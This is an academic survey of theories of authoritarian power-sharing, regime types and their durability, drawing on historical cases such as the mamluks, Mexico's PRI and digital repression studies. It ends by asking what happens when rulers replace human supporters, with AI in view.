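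Strong institutions create a different problem, because a small concession can lead to larger ones. Elites who allow elections may write a constitution that protects their privileges and rely on the threat of a coup to defend it. After a long time out of office, they may no longer have enough influence in the army to threaten a coup. If they foresee this, they may refuse to make the first concession.

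Under coercive enforcement, allies protect their share with weapons. They may hold senior posts in the security forces, or a peace agreement may let former rebels keep their arms. Iraqi governments, for example, have made several autonomy agreements with the Kurds in the north, whose militia, the Peshmerga, made it riskier for Baghdad to break its word.

It also made it easier for the Kurds to become independent in practice after the wars of 1991 and 2003 weakened the central government, because they already had an administration and an army. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect and contrast it with the commitment effect, which makes the ruler's promises more credible. Allies can use the same arms to defend an agreement or to attack the ruler. Whether sharing power makes him safer depends on which effect is larger.

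In Chad, the second effect was stronger. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, describes a 1979 agreement that divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, which were supposed to merge their forces. Before they did, the minister of defence used his own troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

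### When a ruler chooses to share

Meng and colleagues set three conditions for a ruler to share power willingly, one of which is that his rivals can credibly punish him if he refuses. Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support, and other politicians could have deposed him, so he had to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire led a mass independence movement and could govern with far fewer constraints. Rivals can also punish a ruler by leaving or withholding investment. In medieval Europe, merchants could hide their wealth from the king more easily than landowners could hide their fields, and many monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes on trade. In China, the rule of law is stronger in regions where foreign investors dominate, since they can take their money elsewhere.

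The rivals must also be willing to leave the ruler in place once they have a share of power. Scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about how often this is true. Philip Roessler assumes that African rulers could hardly ever make believable promises, so bringing a rival ethnic group into the government gave it a better chance of staging a coup and little reason not to. Anne Meng assumes that some concessions did bind the ruler, so she expects shared power to bring stability. Paine proposes that power-sharing often collapsed where large precolonial states had fought and raided their neighbours for slaves, but that cabinet posts usually worked elsewhere. Theory alone cannot easily settle the disagreement, because each prediction follows largely from what its author assumes about whether rulers could bind themselves.

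Finally, the ruler has to prefer sharing power to fighting. He may not, even if sharing would keep him in office, because he gains less from office if he has to hand over most of his power and income. In Paine's 2024 model, the ruler wants to maximize his lifetime income, and staying in office is a means to that end. The opposition also cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more, so he may choose to fight now from a stronger position rather than bargain later from a weaker one.

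The opposition's expectations can also lead to conflict. If the opposition expects the ruler to share power eventually, it may accept small temporary concessions and wait. The ruler may then put off the deal, a gamble for both sides that sometimes ends in revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democratization, by contrast, a revolution always succeeds when the masses are mobilized, so the ruling elite would rather share power than face one.

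### Excluding rivals

A ruler who decides against sharing power can keep his rivals out of the government, a choice Paine analysed in an earlier paper, *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019). Excluded rivals find it harder to stage a coup but have more reason to rebel. Coups are more likely to succeed than rebellions, because a minister or officer can use the state's own resources and may take power within hours, while rebels have to build an army. In Africa since 1945, ethnic groups with posts in the central government have been 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

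Uganda is Paine's example. At independence in 1962 its government included people from many ethnic groups. In 1966 the prime minister, Milton Obote, a northerner, purged southern officers and cabinet ministers. Members of excluded groups took up arms from the 1970s onwards. The purge removed some potential plotters but left Obote more dependent on the remaining officers, and in 1971 his army commander, Idi Amin, overthrew him.

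The broader record fits the idea that exclusion encourages rebellion. Among authoritarian regimes between 1945 and 2010, those that excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 percent of years, against 15 percent for the others. Personalist regimes, where power centres on one leader, had conflict in 22 percent of years, against 14 percent for other types. These comparisons do not show that exclusion caused the fighting, because rulers may exclude groups they already expect to rebel.

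A large ethnic group with many followers is good at both rebellions and coups. Paine therefore argues that whether a ruler should share power with such a group depends on how much more its size helps it with one than with the other, not just on its strength. The example below uses his illustrative values for the strongest possible rival. The rival would win a rebellion 65 percent of the time, sharing power guarantees it a fifth of state revenue, and fighting destroys 40 percent of what the two sides are fighting over.

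| Rival's chance of winning a coup from inside | Chance of a coup attempt if the ruler shares power | Chance of a rebellion if he excludes the rival | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 49% | Share power |
| 95% | 46% | 49% | Exclude |

In the first row, sharing power reduces the risk of conflict enough to outweigh its drawbacks for the ruler. In the second, a rival brought into the regime would be almost as likely to fight as one left outside, and would nearly always win, so the ruler prefers to exclude the rival and risk a rebellion. Paine cites Angola after independence as an example of the second case.

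The ruler does not always choose the safest option. If the rival in the first row is somewhat weaker (0.8 on Paine's scale from 0 to 1), exclusion carries a 20 percent risk of losing power to a rebellion, and sharing carries a 16 percent risk of losing it to a coup. The ruler still excludes the rival, because doing so lets him keep more of the revenue while he is in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, among others, assume that political survival is a leader's first priority, and on that assumption he would share power.

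Allies can abandon a ruler only if they can live with whoever comes next, so a threat from outside both groups can affect whether they stay loyal. In Malaysia from the 1940s, business elites expected to do very badly if communists took over. A coup would have weakened the government and helped the communists, so the elites had good reason to stand by the government. Paine finds that such a dangerous enemy can make a regime more durable overall. In Egypt in 2011, by contrast, the army expected to keep much of its influence if the protesters won, and it sided with them.

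### What the models leave vague

The threat that restrains the ruler is the hardest part of these models to observe. No coup takes place whether a ruler keeps his promises because his generals would otherwise depose him or because everyone has come to accept the rules. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to tell these two situations apart. A regime may also move from the first to the second as people get used to its rules, and Meng and colleagues regard how this happens as an open question.

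Svolik's distinction between established and contested autocrats has a similar problem. A ruler who has no open conflict with his allies may be an established autocrat whom nobody can remove, or a contested one who has been careful not to provoke them. Historians can often tell which he was years later by checking whether he got away with a purge. This is much harder while he is in office, and his allies may be as uncertain as anyone else. Their chance of success if they try to remove him, the p in the example above, depends partly on what each of them believes about the others.

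Researchers testing these models need a measurable proxy for the balance of power between rulers and their allies. Boix and Svolik use export concentration and the end of the Cold War, and find that both are related to whether dictatorships have legislatures in the way their theory predicts. Neither is a close substitute for knowing who commands the troops. The end of the Cold War also brought foreign pressure on dictators to hold elections and open parliaments, which could produce the same pattern even if that balance had not changed.

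Power-sharing models do not specify precisely what shifts the balance of power between a ruler and his allies. Most use a single number for the allies' strength, which covers money, weapons, followers, information and trust among the plotters. This simplifies the mathematics, but a ruler who disarms his generals and one who reads their messages can then look the same in the model. A general who has lost his troops cannot act even if he knows that his colleagues agree with him, while one whose ruler reads his messages still has his troops but may never find out who would join him.

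## What do personalist, military and party regimes tell us that the models do not?

Selectorate theorists study how many allies a ruler has, and power-sharing theorists study how strong those allies are. Neither group says much about who the allies are, which affects what they lose by giving up political power. An army officer can go back to commanding soldiers, but a party official loses his job and a dictator's relative may lose his life. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) uses such differences to classify 163 dictatorships that had held power since 1946.

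She sorts them by who controls policy and access to office. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, one party dominates policy and access to office, even if other parties may legally compete in elections. In a personalist regime, both depend mostly on one leader. He may be a military officer or have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can act independently of him. Brazil's dictatorship of 1964 to 1985 was therefore military, because senior officers chose each president, while Idi Amin's rule in Uganda was personalist.

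Many personalist regimes start out as something else. The officers who took power in Chile in 1973 picked Augusto Pinochet to lead a junta of equals partly because they found him wooden and respectful of rules, but they misjudged him and he took power for himself. Brazil's officers chose Humberto Castello Branco for similar reasons, and he did resist the temptation to do the same.

### Why each type falls in its own way

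Geddes argues that most professional soldiers care most about the army's survival and unity. She describes an army in which a majority would rather stay in the barracks and a minority wants to govern. If the whole army stays out of politics, the majority gets a payoff of 5 and the minority gets 4. If the whole army takes power, the majority gets 4 and the minority gets 5. But if the minority attempts a coup alone and fails, it gets −20, because the plotters face dismissal or execution. Each faction would rather follow the other than act alone.

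This is why a few plotters can often get an entire army to follow them. In Spain in 1981, a small group of officers seized the parliament and expected the other officers to accept it. King Juan Carlos telephoned the senior commanders and told them that he would resist, and the coup collapsed. One of the conspirators later said that next time they should cut the King's phone line.

The same preference makes military rule fragile. When quarrels over policy or leadership threaten to split the army, most officers would rather return to the barracks, where they can usually keep their careers and salaries.

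Unlike military officers, party officials have no barracks to return to if they lose office. In Geddes's example, the leader's faction gets a payoff of 10 and its rivals get 8 if they hold office together. If the leader's faction pushes the rivals out, it gets 9 and they get 3. If both lose office, both get nothing. Neither side gains from a split, so party leaders usually try to co-opt their critics.

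Members of a personal clique also want the regime to last, but they may profit from excluding others, since fewer people then share the money. People they exclude risk poverty, exile, prison or assassination. Most insiders have no following of their own and have taken part in the regime's corruption, so they stand by the leader as long as he can pay them. Personalist regimes rarely outlive their leader, perhaps because he has removed every able subordinate. Only four of the 51 in Geddes's data survived for long after the dictator's death or removal, and in three of those a son or son-in-law succeeded him.

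| Type of regime | Average length of regimes that had ended by 1998 | Share still in power in 1998 | Average share falling in a five-year period | Change in income per person in the year before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 11% | 35% | +0.4% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 16% | 20% | −0.5% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 50% | 8% | about −4% |

The averages understate the gap between military and party rule. Half of the party regimes were still in power, and those had already lasted an average of 35 years. Geddes also left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military. The last column supports her account of officers' motives, because military governments fell even when the economy was growing slightly, while party governments typically survived until a severe slump.

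### What comes after the fall

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, extended the data to 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, including the monarchies and short-lived regimes that Geddes had left out. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship. Military regimes were the only type that gave way to democracy more often than not, and personalist regimes were the least likely to do so. Since 1990 every type has become more likely to give way to democracy, but their ranking has not changed.

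The types also differ in how they end. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 percent of the party regimes. Most military regimes ended without force, through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of endings without force.

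Personalist rulers have good reason to fight to the end. When another dictatorship replaced their regime, they had a 16 percent chance of avoiding exile, prison and death, and when a democracy replaced it, the chance was still only 36 percent. For leaders of party regimes, the corresponding chances were 36 and 80 percent. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a surviving party or professional army can protect a former leader and enforce promises of immunity, whereas a personalist ruler leaves no such organization behind. These are simple comparisons, though, and leaders who agreed to elections may have had fewer enemies in the first place.

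### Magaloni's alternative

Geddes assumes that leaders in different kinds of regime want different things. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, assumes instead that every dictator wants to stay in office and take as much income as he can. In her account, party regimes last because a party can make the ruler's promises to insiders believable.

She describes a politician who can either build a conspiracy or work within the regime. If he works within the regime, he is no threat, so the ruler has no reason to reward him. If he builds a conspiracy strong enough to win, the ruler cannot buy him off with a single payment, because he will take the money and rebel anyway. Politicians therefore have a reason to conspire.

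A ruler can escape this problem by letting a party decide who gets the lesser offices. Suppose that a politician has a 30 percent chance of seizing a presidency worth 1,000, and that plotting and rebelling would cost him 100. Rebellion is then worth 200 to him. Suppose also that the party gives him a 50 percent chance each year, starting next year, of holding an office worth 50. If he values a payment next year at 90 percent of the same payment today, staying loyal is worth 225, so he does not rebel.

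If purges cut his yearly chance of office to 40 percent, loyalty is worth only 180 and he rebels. He also rebels if he thinks the party has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, which cuts the value of loyalty to about 147. (Magaloni's version lets the offices become more valuable as a career advances.) The promise keeps members loyal only while they expect the party to last and the ruler does not purge too many of them.

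Her main example is Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). Its founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, won the cooperation of other warlords in 1929 by ruling out his own re-election. For nearly 70 years the party replaced the president every six years, so an ambitious politician could wait his turn instead of planning an assassination.

Mexico also allowed opposition parties. Magaloni argues that this strengthens a ruler's own party against him, because senior members who feel cheated can leave and run for election, which is safer than attempting a coup. To prevent such a split, the ruler has to share more with them. Allowing opposition also makes the regime easier to defeat. In her data for 1950 to 2000, about 95 percent of one-party dictatorships survived for more than ten years, compared with about 75 percent of party regimes that allowed opposition in parliament and fewer than 10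 percent of military regimes.

Magaloni regards military rule as a failed attempt at power-sharing, most likely where the opposition is so far from the ruler ideologically that he cannot win it over with offices. This may explain why military regimes are short-lived, but not why officers so often negotiate their own departure. Geddes explains this by pointing out that officers can return to the barracks. The two accounts are compatible if every ruler and ally wants to keep what he has, but officers can keep more of it after leaving government than other rulers and allies can.

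Geddes and Magaloni disagree about parties. According to Geddes, factions hold together until an outside shock changes what they gain from cooperating. Magaloni expects the party to become vulnerable as soon as its members stop believing that loyalty will be rewarded, even if nothing outside the regime has changed.

### Two juntas with small coalitions

In selectorate theory, dominant-party rule combines a large selectorate with a small winning coalition, while in a monarchy both groups are small. Geddes and colleagues agree that the group a dictator depends on is central, but they focus more on the interests it represents and whether it can restrain him. They point out that a military regime and a personalist regime may have the same ratio of coalition to selectorate, although only the military regime's officers can restrain the leader.

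Officers seized power in Uganda in 1971 and in Argentina in 1976. Both governments relied on a small number of armed men, and neither would earn the points for civilian rule or competitive parties on the scale that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use to estimate W. But the Argentine commanders had spent months before their coup negotiating how to share power. Although their first president tried to back out of an agreement to rotate the office, senior officers kept the power to choose the president. In Uganda, Amin excluded most of the army from decisions.

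Both regimes then lost a war. After Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, fellow officers removed President Leopoldo Galtieri, and the army handed power to an elected government the following year. Uganda had no comparable group of officers who could remove Amin and negotiate a way out. He stayed in power until Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him from the capital in 1979.

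A defender of selectorate theory could reply that Argentina's coalition was really larger, since it included much of the officer corps. Nobody has counted either coalition, so this is hard to test. Argentina was also much richer than Uganda, which may have helped it become a democracy. But an observer in 1978 could not have worked out from coalition size alone which ruler's colleagues could dismiss him.

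### Does the typology explain, or only sort?

Part of the difference in how long regime types last comes from how Geddes classified them. She classified a regime that changed over time by its later, usually more stable period. If an officer takes power in a coup and makes himself sole ruler, the regime therefore counts as personalist, but if his colleagues overthrow him first, it counts as military. Some short-lived attempts at personal rule thus lower the average duration of military regimes. Similarly, a country can qualify as a single-party regime if the ruling party has never lost control of the executive since coming to power, which favours parties that last.

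Her other findings do not follow from the definitions. The definition of a military regime does not imply that such a regime will fall while incomes are still rising, or that its leaders will negotiate. The theory predicts both, but Geddes devised it to explain transitions that scholars had already studied, and she describes her data as preliminary support.

The differences between regime types may also come from the conditions that produced them. If military rule arises where no bargain with the opposition is possible, as Magaloni suggests, the lack of a bargain may be why it is short-lived. Geddes found that military regimes were still more likely to lead to democracy when she controlled for economic development, but the effect was smaller. Geddes and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons cannot show whether personalist rule damages a country's prospects for democracy or grows out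 of conditions that had already damaged them.

Critics also object to Geddes's hybrids, which make up roughly a fifth of the regimes in her table of durations. They include Pinochet's Chile and Suharto's Indonesia, where the army kept some influence of its own. Magaloni complains that so many hybrids blur the distinctions between types. She drops the personalist type because other scholars have argued that every dictatorship is personalist to some degree. But her own categories count any regime led by a serving officer as military, so they group a strongman who has sidelined his generals with a junta that can dismiss its president.

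Regimes that change type are a bigger problem. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes since 1789, finds that the two most common endings are coups and transformations guided by the incumbent. Geddes and colleagues respond by dating each regime more precisely. Current or former officers led Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but they count three regimes in that period: a populist general allied with civilian groups until 1969, a collegial junta until 1971, and then the personal rule of Hugo Banzer. More precise dating works when power passes to a different group, but not when the same ruler slowly gains power over the same colleagues.

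### Measuring personalism year by year

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the same three authors therefore treat personalism as something that can rise or fall from one year to the next. Their index combines eight indicators of whether power has moved from other insiders to the leader:

- He personally controls the security services.
- He creates paramilitary forces or a guard loyal to himself.
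- He promotes officers for loyalty or for belonging to his own group.
- He imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial.
- He controls appointments to high office.
- He creates a new party to support him.
- He chooses the members of the party's executive committee.
- That committee merely approves his decisions.

A statistical model turns the answers into a score for each year. Yearly scores can distinguish China under Hu Jintao, who shared decisions with his colleagues, from China under Xi Jinping, who had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, whereas a fixed label gives both the same regime type. They can also track a leader's progress towards what Svolik calls established autocracy. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, extends the approach by using dozens of features of dictatorships to measure party dominance, military rule and personalism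 separately. A regime can then score high on two of them at once, so a case like Chile no longer needs its own category.

The most useful result of this change is the finding in Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that personalism makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-based ones. No single average for "personalist regimes" could show this. Both theories help to explain it. A strongman who sidelines his fellow officers weakens the people most likely to take the army back to barracks. A party leader who takes over appointments breaks the promise that, in Magaloni's account, kept his colleagues loyal. The finding about parties favours her account over Geddes's original view that party regimes seldom break down from within.

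Economic studies point in a similar direction. *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?* (Nyrup, 2020) used data on government members to follow individual autocrats over time, and found that the economy did better under the same ruler when he was more constrained. This comparison removes many of the differences between countries, though the effect might also run the other way if a failing economy prompts a ruler to purge his colleagues. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu found that the most personalist autocracies did worse economically than both democracies and institutionalized dictatorships, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist penalty new research shows differences between dictatorships* (2025).

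The yearly index has its own weakness, because most of its indicators record a ruler using power that he may have gained well before. If he became able to read his generals' messages, his score would not rise until he promoted, purged or bypassed someone as a result.

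## What happened when earlier rulers replaced their supporters?

Rulers replaced their supporters long before AI, and what happened to them tests all three frameworks. Medieval Muslim rulers bought slave soldiers instead of depending on landed nobles. In the early 2000s, dictators began to use software for work that informers and censors had done by hand. Other dictators opened their economies, which enriched business people who had not been among the rulers' allies. Much else was changing at the same time in each case, so none is a clean experiment.

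### Slave soldiers instead of nobles

Early medieval kings in western Europe collected too little tax to pay an army. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2013) describes how Charlemagne, the Frankish king who ruled much of the region around 800, made landholders send troops instead of money. Small owners pooled their land with larger ones to escape service, and fighting on horseback favoured men who could afford a horse and armour. Kings rewarded these men with land, and a baron brought his own equipment, archers and infantry to battle. Many Muslim rulers relied instead on mamluks, military slaves imported from non-Muslim lands. A sultan with such an army did not need troops from local notables, so the notables had little to bargain with.

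A ruler who can buy soldiers abroad has a nearly unlimited supply of replacements. Selectorate theorists would expect this to strengthen the loyalty norm, since a soldier who helps a challenger is unlikely to keep his place if the challenger wins. If so, sultans should have paid their supporters less than kings did and been at least as safe.

Power-sharing theorists would expect the barons' private troops to make a king's promises more believable but also make him easier to overthrow. Their theory does not establish which effect was larger. It implies that a sultan who sidelined the notables was still in danger, because the commanders of the slave regiments could now threaten him.

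Geddes's reasoning about what allies lose when they give up power helps here, although her regime types describe dictatorships after 1946 and don't extend easily to the Middle Ages. A mamluk had much more to lose from a change of ruler than a baron did, because he came from abroad and owed his position to the ruler who had bought him, while a baron who fell out of favour might keep his land and his local following.

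Blaydes and Chaney tested their explanation by comparing how long rulers in the two regions stayed on the throne, which they treat as a measure of political stability. Reigns were about equally short in both regions in the eighth century but began to diverge during the tenth. Christian kings, who had stronger nobles, came to rule for longer than Muslim sultans, partly because rivals overthrew fewer of them.

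This is the reverse of what selectorate theory seemed to predict. Defenders of the theory could argue that a sultan's selectorate included only the mamluks already in his army, not every possible recruit. The winning coalition and the selectorate would then both be small, and the loyalty norm weak. That is a reasonable way to describe a slave army, but the theory does not specify this definition in advance. The finding is easier to reconcile with power-sharing theory, if the barons' ability to enforce promises mattered more than their ability to rebel.

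European kings ended up with the safer arrangement largely because they had little choice. They paid their soldiers in land, which gave the soldiers an independent base, because they had almost nothing else to pay with. With enough money, many kings might have bought slave soldiers, as sultans did. Paine's models allow for this choice because a ruler in them can prefer a larger income to a safer throne.

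### Egypt in 1250

The mamluks of Egypt not only deposed a sultan but took the state for themselves. The timeline in LOUIS's *Western Europe and Byzantium circa 1000–1500 CE*, a textbook chapter, places their coup during the Seventh Crusade of 1248 to 1254, in which Egypt defeated Louis IX of France. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who had built up a large mamluk corps, died during the campaign. His son Turanshah began to promote his own followers over his father's mamluks, who killed him in 1250. One of their commanders soon became sultan.

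When Turanshah took the throne, the loyalty norm worked against him because his father's mamluks feared losing their places if he stayed. They were armed, gathered in one place, and had just fought together. They trusted one another despite having no roots in the country. A purge works only if its victims can't respond in time, and the mamluks had time because they expected one.

Later sultans were no safer. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) describes the Mamluk Sultanate as having no hereditary principle and suffering frequent coups, although descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held the title for about a century, often as figureheads. But the sultanate lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, far longer than the 8.8 years that Geddes's military regimes survived on average. One possible reason is that the mamluks had no way to leave government with their careers intact, as modern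 officers usually can by returning to the barracks, so they fought over the throne but kept the regime.

### Were the nobles really the reason?

Economists and political scientists have cited Blaydes and Chaney's paper widely, but historians have mostly ignored it. *Feudalism as a contested concept*, an admiring post on the Broadstreet blog, questions some of the paper's history but doubts that this is why historians neglect it. Rulers relied on levies of troops long before Charlemagne, and the charge of armoured horsemen dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. If that date is right, this kind of warfare cannot have started a divergence that was already under way in the tenth.

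The admirer sees the paper's central concept as a bigger obstacle, because many medieval historians reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions to be useful. Twenty years later, Susan Reynolds argued that later lawyers had largely invented the legal bond between lord and vassal at the centre of the concept. These criticisms weaken the paper's explanation but not its comparison of reigns, because kings' dates don't depend on what historians call their government. If barons' obligations and privileges varied greatly from place to place, "feudal institutions" is a vague explanation of what restrained kings.

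Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, offer a different explanation based on succession rules. A ruler without an heir cannot reward anyone after his death, so his allies have little reason to stay loyal as he ages. Naming an heir creates a new danger, because the heir has the means and a motive to take the throne early. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both problems because everyone knows who comes next, and he is usually young enough to wait. Among 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, they found fewer depositions where this rule applied.

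Smith's data on more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799 show the same pattern. Rulers in dynasties where sons succeeded fathers reigned for just over 15 years on average, compared with about 6 for other rulers. Part of the gap arises because sons come to the throne younger than brothers do. Smith attributes the spread of these succession rules to warfare. In lands exposed to the cavalry armies of Inner Asia, a dynasty needed a capable commander, so its customs favoured a violent contest for the throne over the succession of a child with a good claim. Rulers about 2,000 kilometres from Inner Asia could expect to reign roughly 50 percent longer than those in the region.

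Imperial China doesn't fit Blaydes and Chaney's argument well. Smith cites research by Wang finding that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than European monarchs because they had more sons to choose an heir from. Imperial China governed mainly through appointed officials, not barons with private armies, so landed nobles can't be necessary for long reigns.

Primogeniture does not fully explain the European pattern either. It became the dominant rule in most large European states only by about 1300, and Smith finds that succession from father to son was still uncommon in Europe around 1000, when reigns had already begun to diverge. Nobles may have helped to start the divergence, and succession rules may have helped to widen it. The two explanations also overlap, because a king's promises to his allies are more likely to be kept after he dies if the throne passes predictably from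 father to son. Where commanders of a slave army seized the throne from one another, no ruler could credibly make promises that would outlast him.

### Software instead of informers

East Germany had about one secret-police spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could recruit, train and arm so many people. By 2020, a government could buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group of officials to run it. By then, the Chinese company Huawei had deployed such systems in more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright asked what dictators gained from such technology between 2001 and 2017.

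Selectorate theorists would not expect replacing informers to change the size of the winning coalition (W), since informers do not belong to it. But in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version, a ruler who blocks communication is cutting core public goods, which makes a revolt less likely to succeed. Power-sharing theorists would also expect the ruler to control the public better, but not to gain protection from allies with troops. For regime-type scholars, the effect would depend on who ran the system, because a leader who personally controls the security services scores higher on the index of personalism.

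The frameworks agree that protest should fall. They are less clear about how much longer the regime should last, because that depends on whether protesters or insiders are the greater danger. Frantz and colleagues show that the danger shifted from insiders toward protesters. Coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protests 23 percent. These figures count whole regimes, whereas Svolik counted leaders, so a coup in which one general replaced another within the same regime appears only in his data. Still, a tool that prevented protest should have been worth more to a dictator in 2010 than in 1970.

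To measure digital repression, Frantz and colleagues combined six expert ratings from the Digital Society Project, a survey of how governments and citizens use the internet. The ratings cover censorship and monitoring of social media, shutdowns of social media and of the internet, website filtering, and state-controlled alternatives to social media. Frantz and colleagues then tested whether protest in a dictatorship became less likely in the year after its score rose. They followed each dictatorship over time rather than comparing, say, North Korea with Mexico. They used the previous year's score because events may influence experts' ratings. Tunisia's score, for instance, dropped in 2011 after protesters had toppled Ben Ali, so in a same-year comparison the drop could have looked like a cause of the uprising.

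The researchers also adjusted for the government's technical capacity, population size, how long the leader had ruled, the time since the last protest, citizens' use of online media and the upward trend in both protest and repression. They found that more digital repression lowered the risk of protest. The true effect may be larger, because governments probably tighten controls when they expect trouble, which would make digital repression look less effective than it is.

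But dictators who used more digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. Frantz and colleagues conclude that the new tools complemented the old ones instead of replacing them. Some of the fall in protest they found may be due to arrests and torture, which are not among the main factors they adjust for.

The Cambodian example has the same problem. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government used brute force, blocked Facebook for a time and closed internet cafés in one province. The movement was fading by July 2014, and the yearly number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government set up its "Cyber War Team" only in late 2014 and passed a law tightening its hold on telecommunications in late 2015. These measures may have kept people from returning to the streets, but they can't explain why the movement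 was already fading.

Dictatorships with more digital repression also lasted somewhat longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The tools may still have helped regimes survive, since few regimes collapse in any 17-year period and even a useful effect could be hard to detect. But heavy digital repression does not guarantee survival. Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia ranked behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan, and ahead of China, in Frantz and colleagues' ranking of average scores, and a popular uprising still brought it down.

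The study's data end in 2017, before governments had language models to read and censor what people write. The index has no separate item for AI, and two of its six items measure shutdowns, which require little technical skill. Eritrea and Tajikistan used more digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest because a government can switch off a network without being able to read what is on it. A shutdown also gives the ruler no information, so it can't replace an informer. The study is better evidence about whether digital control reduces protest than about whether software can do an informer's job.

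Some governments were already using the internet to watch their own officials. Chinese censors, for example, often left up posts about local corruption, which let the leadership see how its officials were performing. The index does not measure this use separately, so the study cannot show whether it protected any ruler from a coup.

### New money beside old allies

Economic liberalization is a less obvious kind of replacement, because the old supporters stay in place. A government sells state firms, removes regulations and opens the country to trade and investment, and people outside the regime grow rich. Forty years ago, many economists and officials expected this to weaken dictators' control. Following Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, they argued that people who no longer depended on the state for jobs and credit would be freer to organize against it.

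Kaire argues in his book *The Road to Repression* that liberalization often increased repression. Human rights abuses rose in Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal after they liberalized, and he reports a similar pattern in about half of all autocracies after they opened their economies. His explanation is that party officials, officers and other insiders who already controlled the state could lose influence if a new business class or a stronger opposition later forced its way into the regime. If these insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the ruler has to reassure them, and one way is to crack down on outsiders.

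Selectorate theory does not lead naturally to this prediction. New people with money and influence give a ruler more potential supporters, so the old ones should become easier to replace and accept less. Power-sharing models fit better, because in them allies can act before they become replaceable. Suppose a group of party bosses receives 40 a year, and rebelling now would bring them 30 a year on average. If they expect reform to cut their income to 10 next year, loyalty brings 50 over two years and rebellion brings 60, so they rebel. If a crackdown on the opposition convinces them that they will still receive 25 next year, loyalty brings 65, so they stay loyal.

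The ruler could also keep them by paying 15 more at once. But privatization leaves him with fewer state jobs and contracts to hand out, and a promise of higher pay later would not help because nobody could enforce it. Reversing the reforms would reassure the bosses too, but Kaire points out that the United States and other foreign powers were quick to punish governments that did so. Repression let a ruler satisfy both the bosses and the foreign powers, because it weakened the people the bosses feared and left the reforms in place.

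Mexico is his clearest example. Its presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated, to compensate the party elite for reforms that threatened its influence. This adds to Magaloni's account of the same party, in which presidents kept senior members loyal with a fair chance of future office. Market reforms made the value of that office uncertain, and repression was a way of restoring it.

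Under Kaire's theory, the pattern should not appear where insiders are weak, because the ruler has no need to appease them. This condition resembles Svolik's distinction between contested and established autocracy. It also helps with a puzzle for regime-type scholars, who would otherwise expect a personalist ruler to be more brutal than a party that shares power. A party elite strong enough to restrain its leader may also be strong enough to demand that he repress other people, so limits that protect a dictator's allies can harm everyone else.

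The evidence for Kaire's argument is not decisive. About half of these governments became more repressive, but it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. Reform also closes factories and raises prices, and governments may simply be arresting people who strike in response. Comparing countries where reform caused similar hardship but insiders differed in strength would help separate the two explanations. If Kaire is right, repression should rise mainly where insiders were strong.

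Cuba and Venezuela, both liberalizing under American pressure in 2026, may provide a test. Kaire thinks Cuba's insiders have grown stronger, because Raúl Castro expanded the party's role in the late 2010s and the army secured economic privileges that the leader can't easily withdraw. He therefore expects further reform to bring more repression there. In Venezuela, the American raid that removed Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 may have given insiders more independence, but he thinks it's too early to tell.

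Kaire sees the AI boom as another change in where wealth and influence come from, but the Chinese case he discusses differs from Mexico's. Mexican reform helped people whose money did not depend on the president, whereas Chinese AI firms need the state's approval, so Xi Jinping can use the newcomers against the old insiders. Kaire's theory would imply a harsher outcome where a weaker dictator faces powerful generals or party bosses. If AI entrepreneurs began to threaten the position of these colleagues, the dictator might have to repress the public to keep their support. Kaire does not make that forecast.

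### Replacements who could rebel

Slave soldiers and business people could both become independent political forces. The mamluks weighed what they had against what they might lose, agreed among themselves and acted. Entrepreneurs can move their money abroad or finance an opposition. All three frameworks assume that whoever works for a ruler wants something in return and may look for it elsewhere, so these cases cannot show what happens when the replacement wants nothing.

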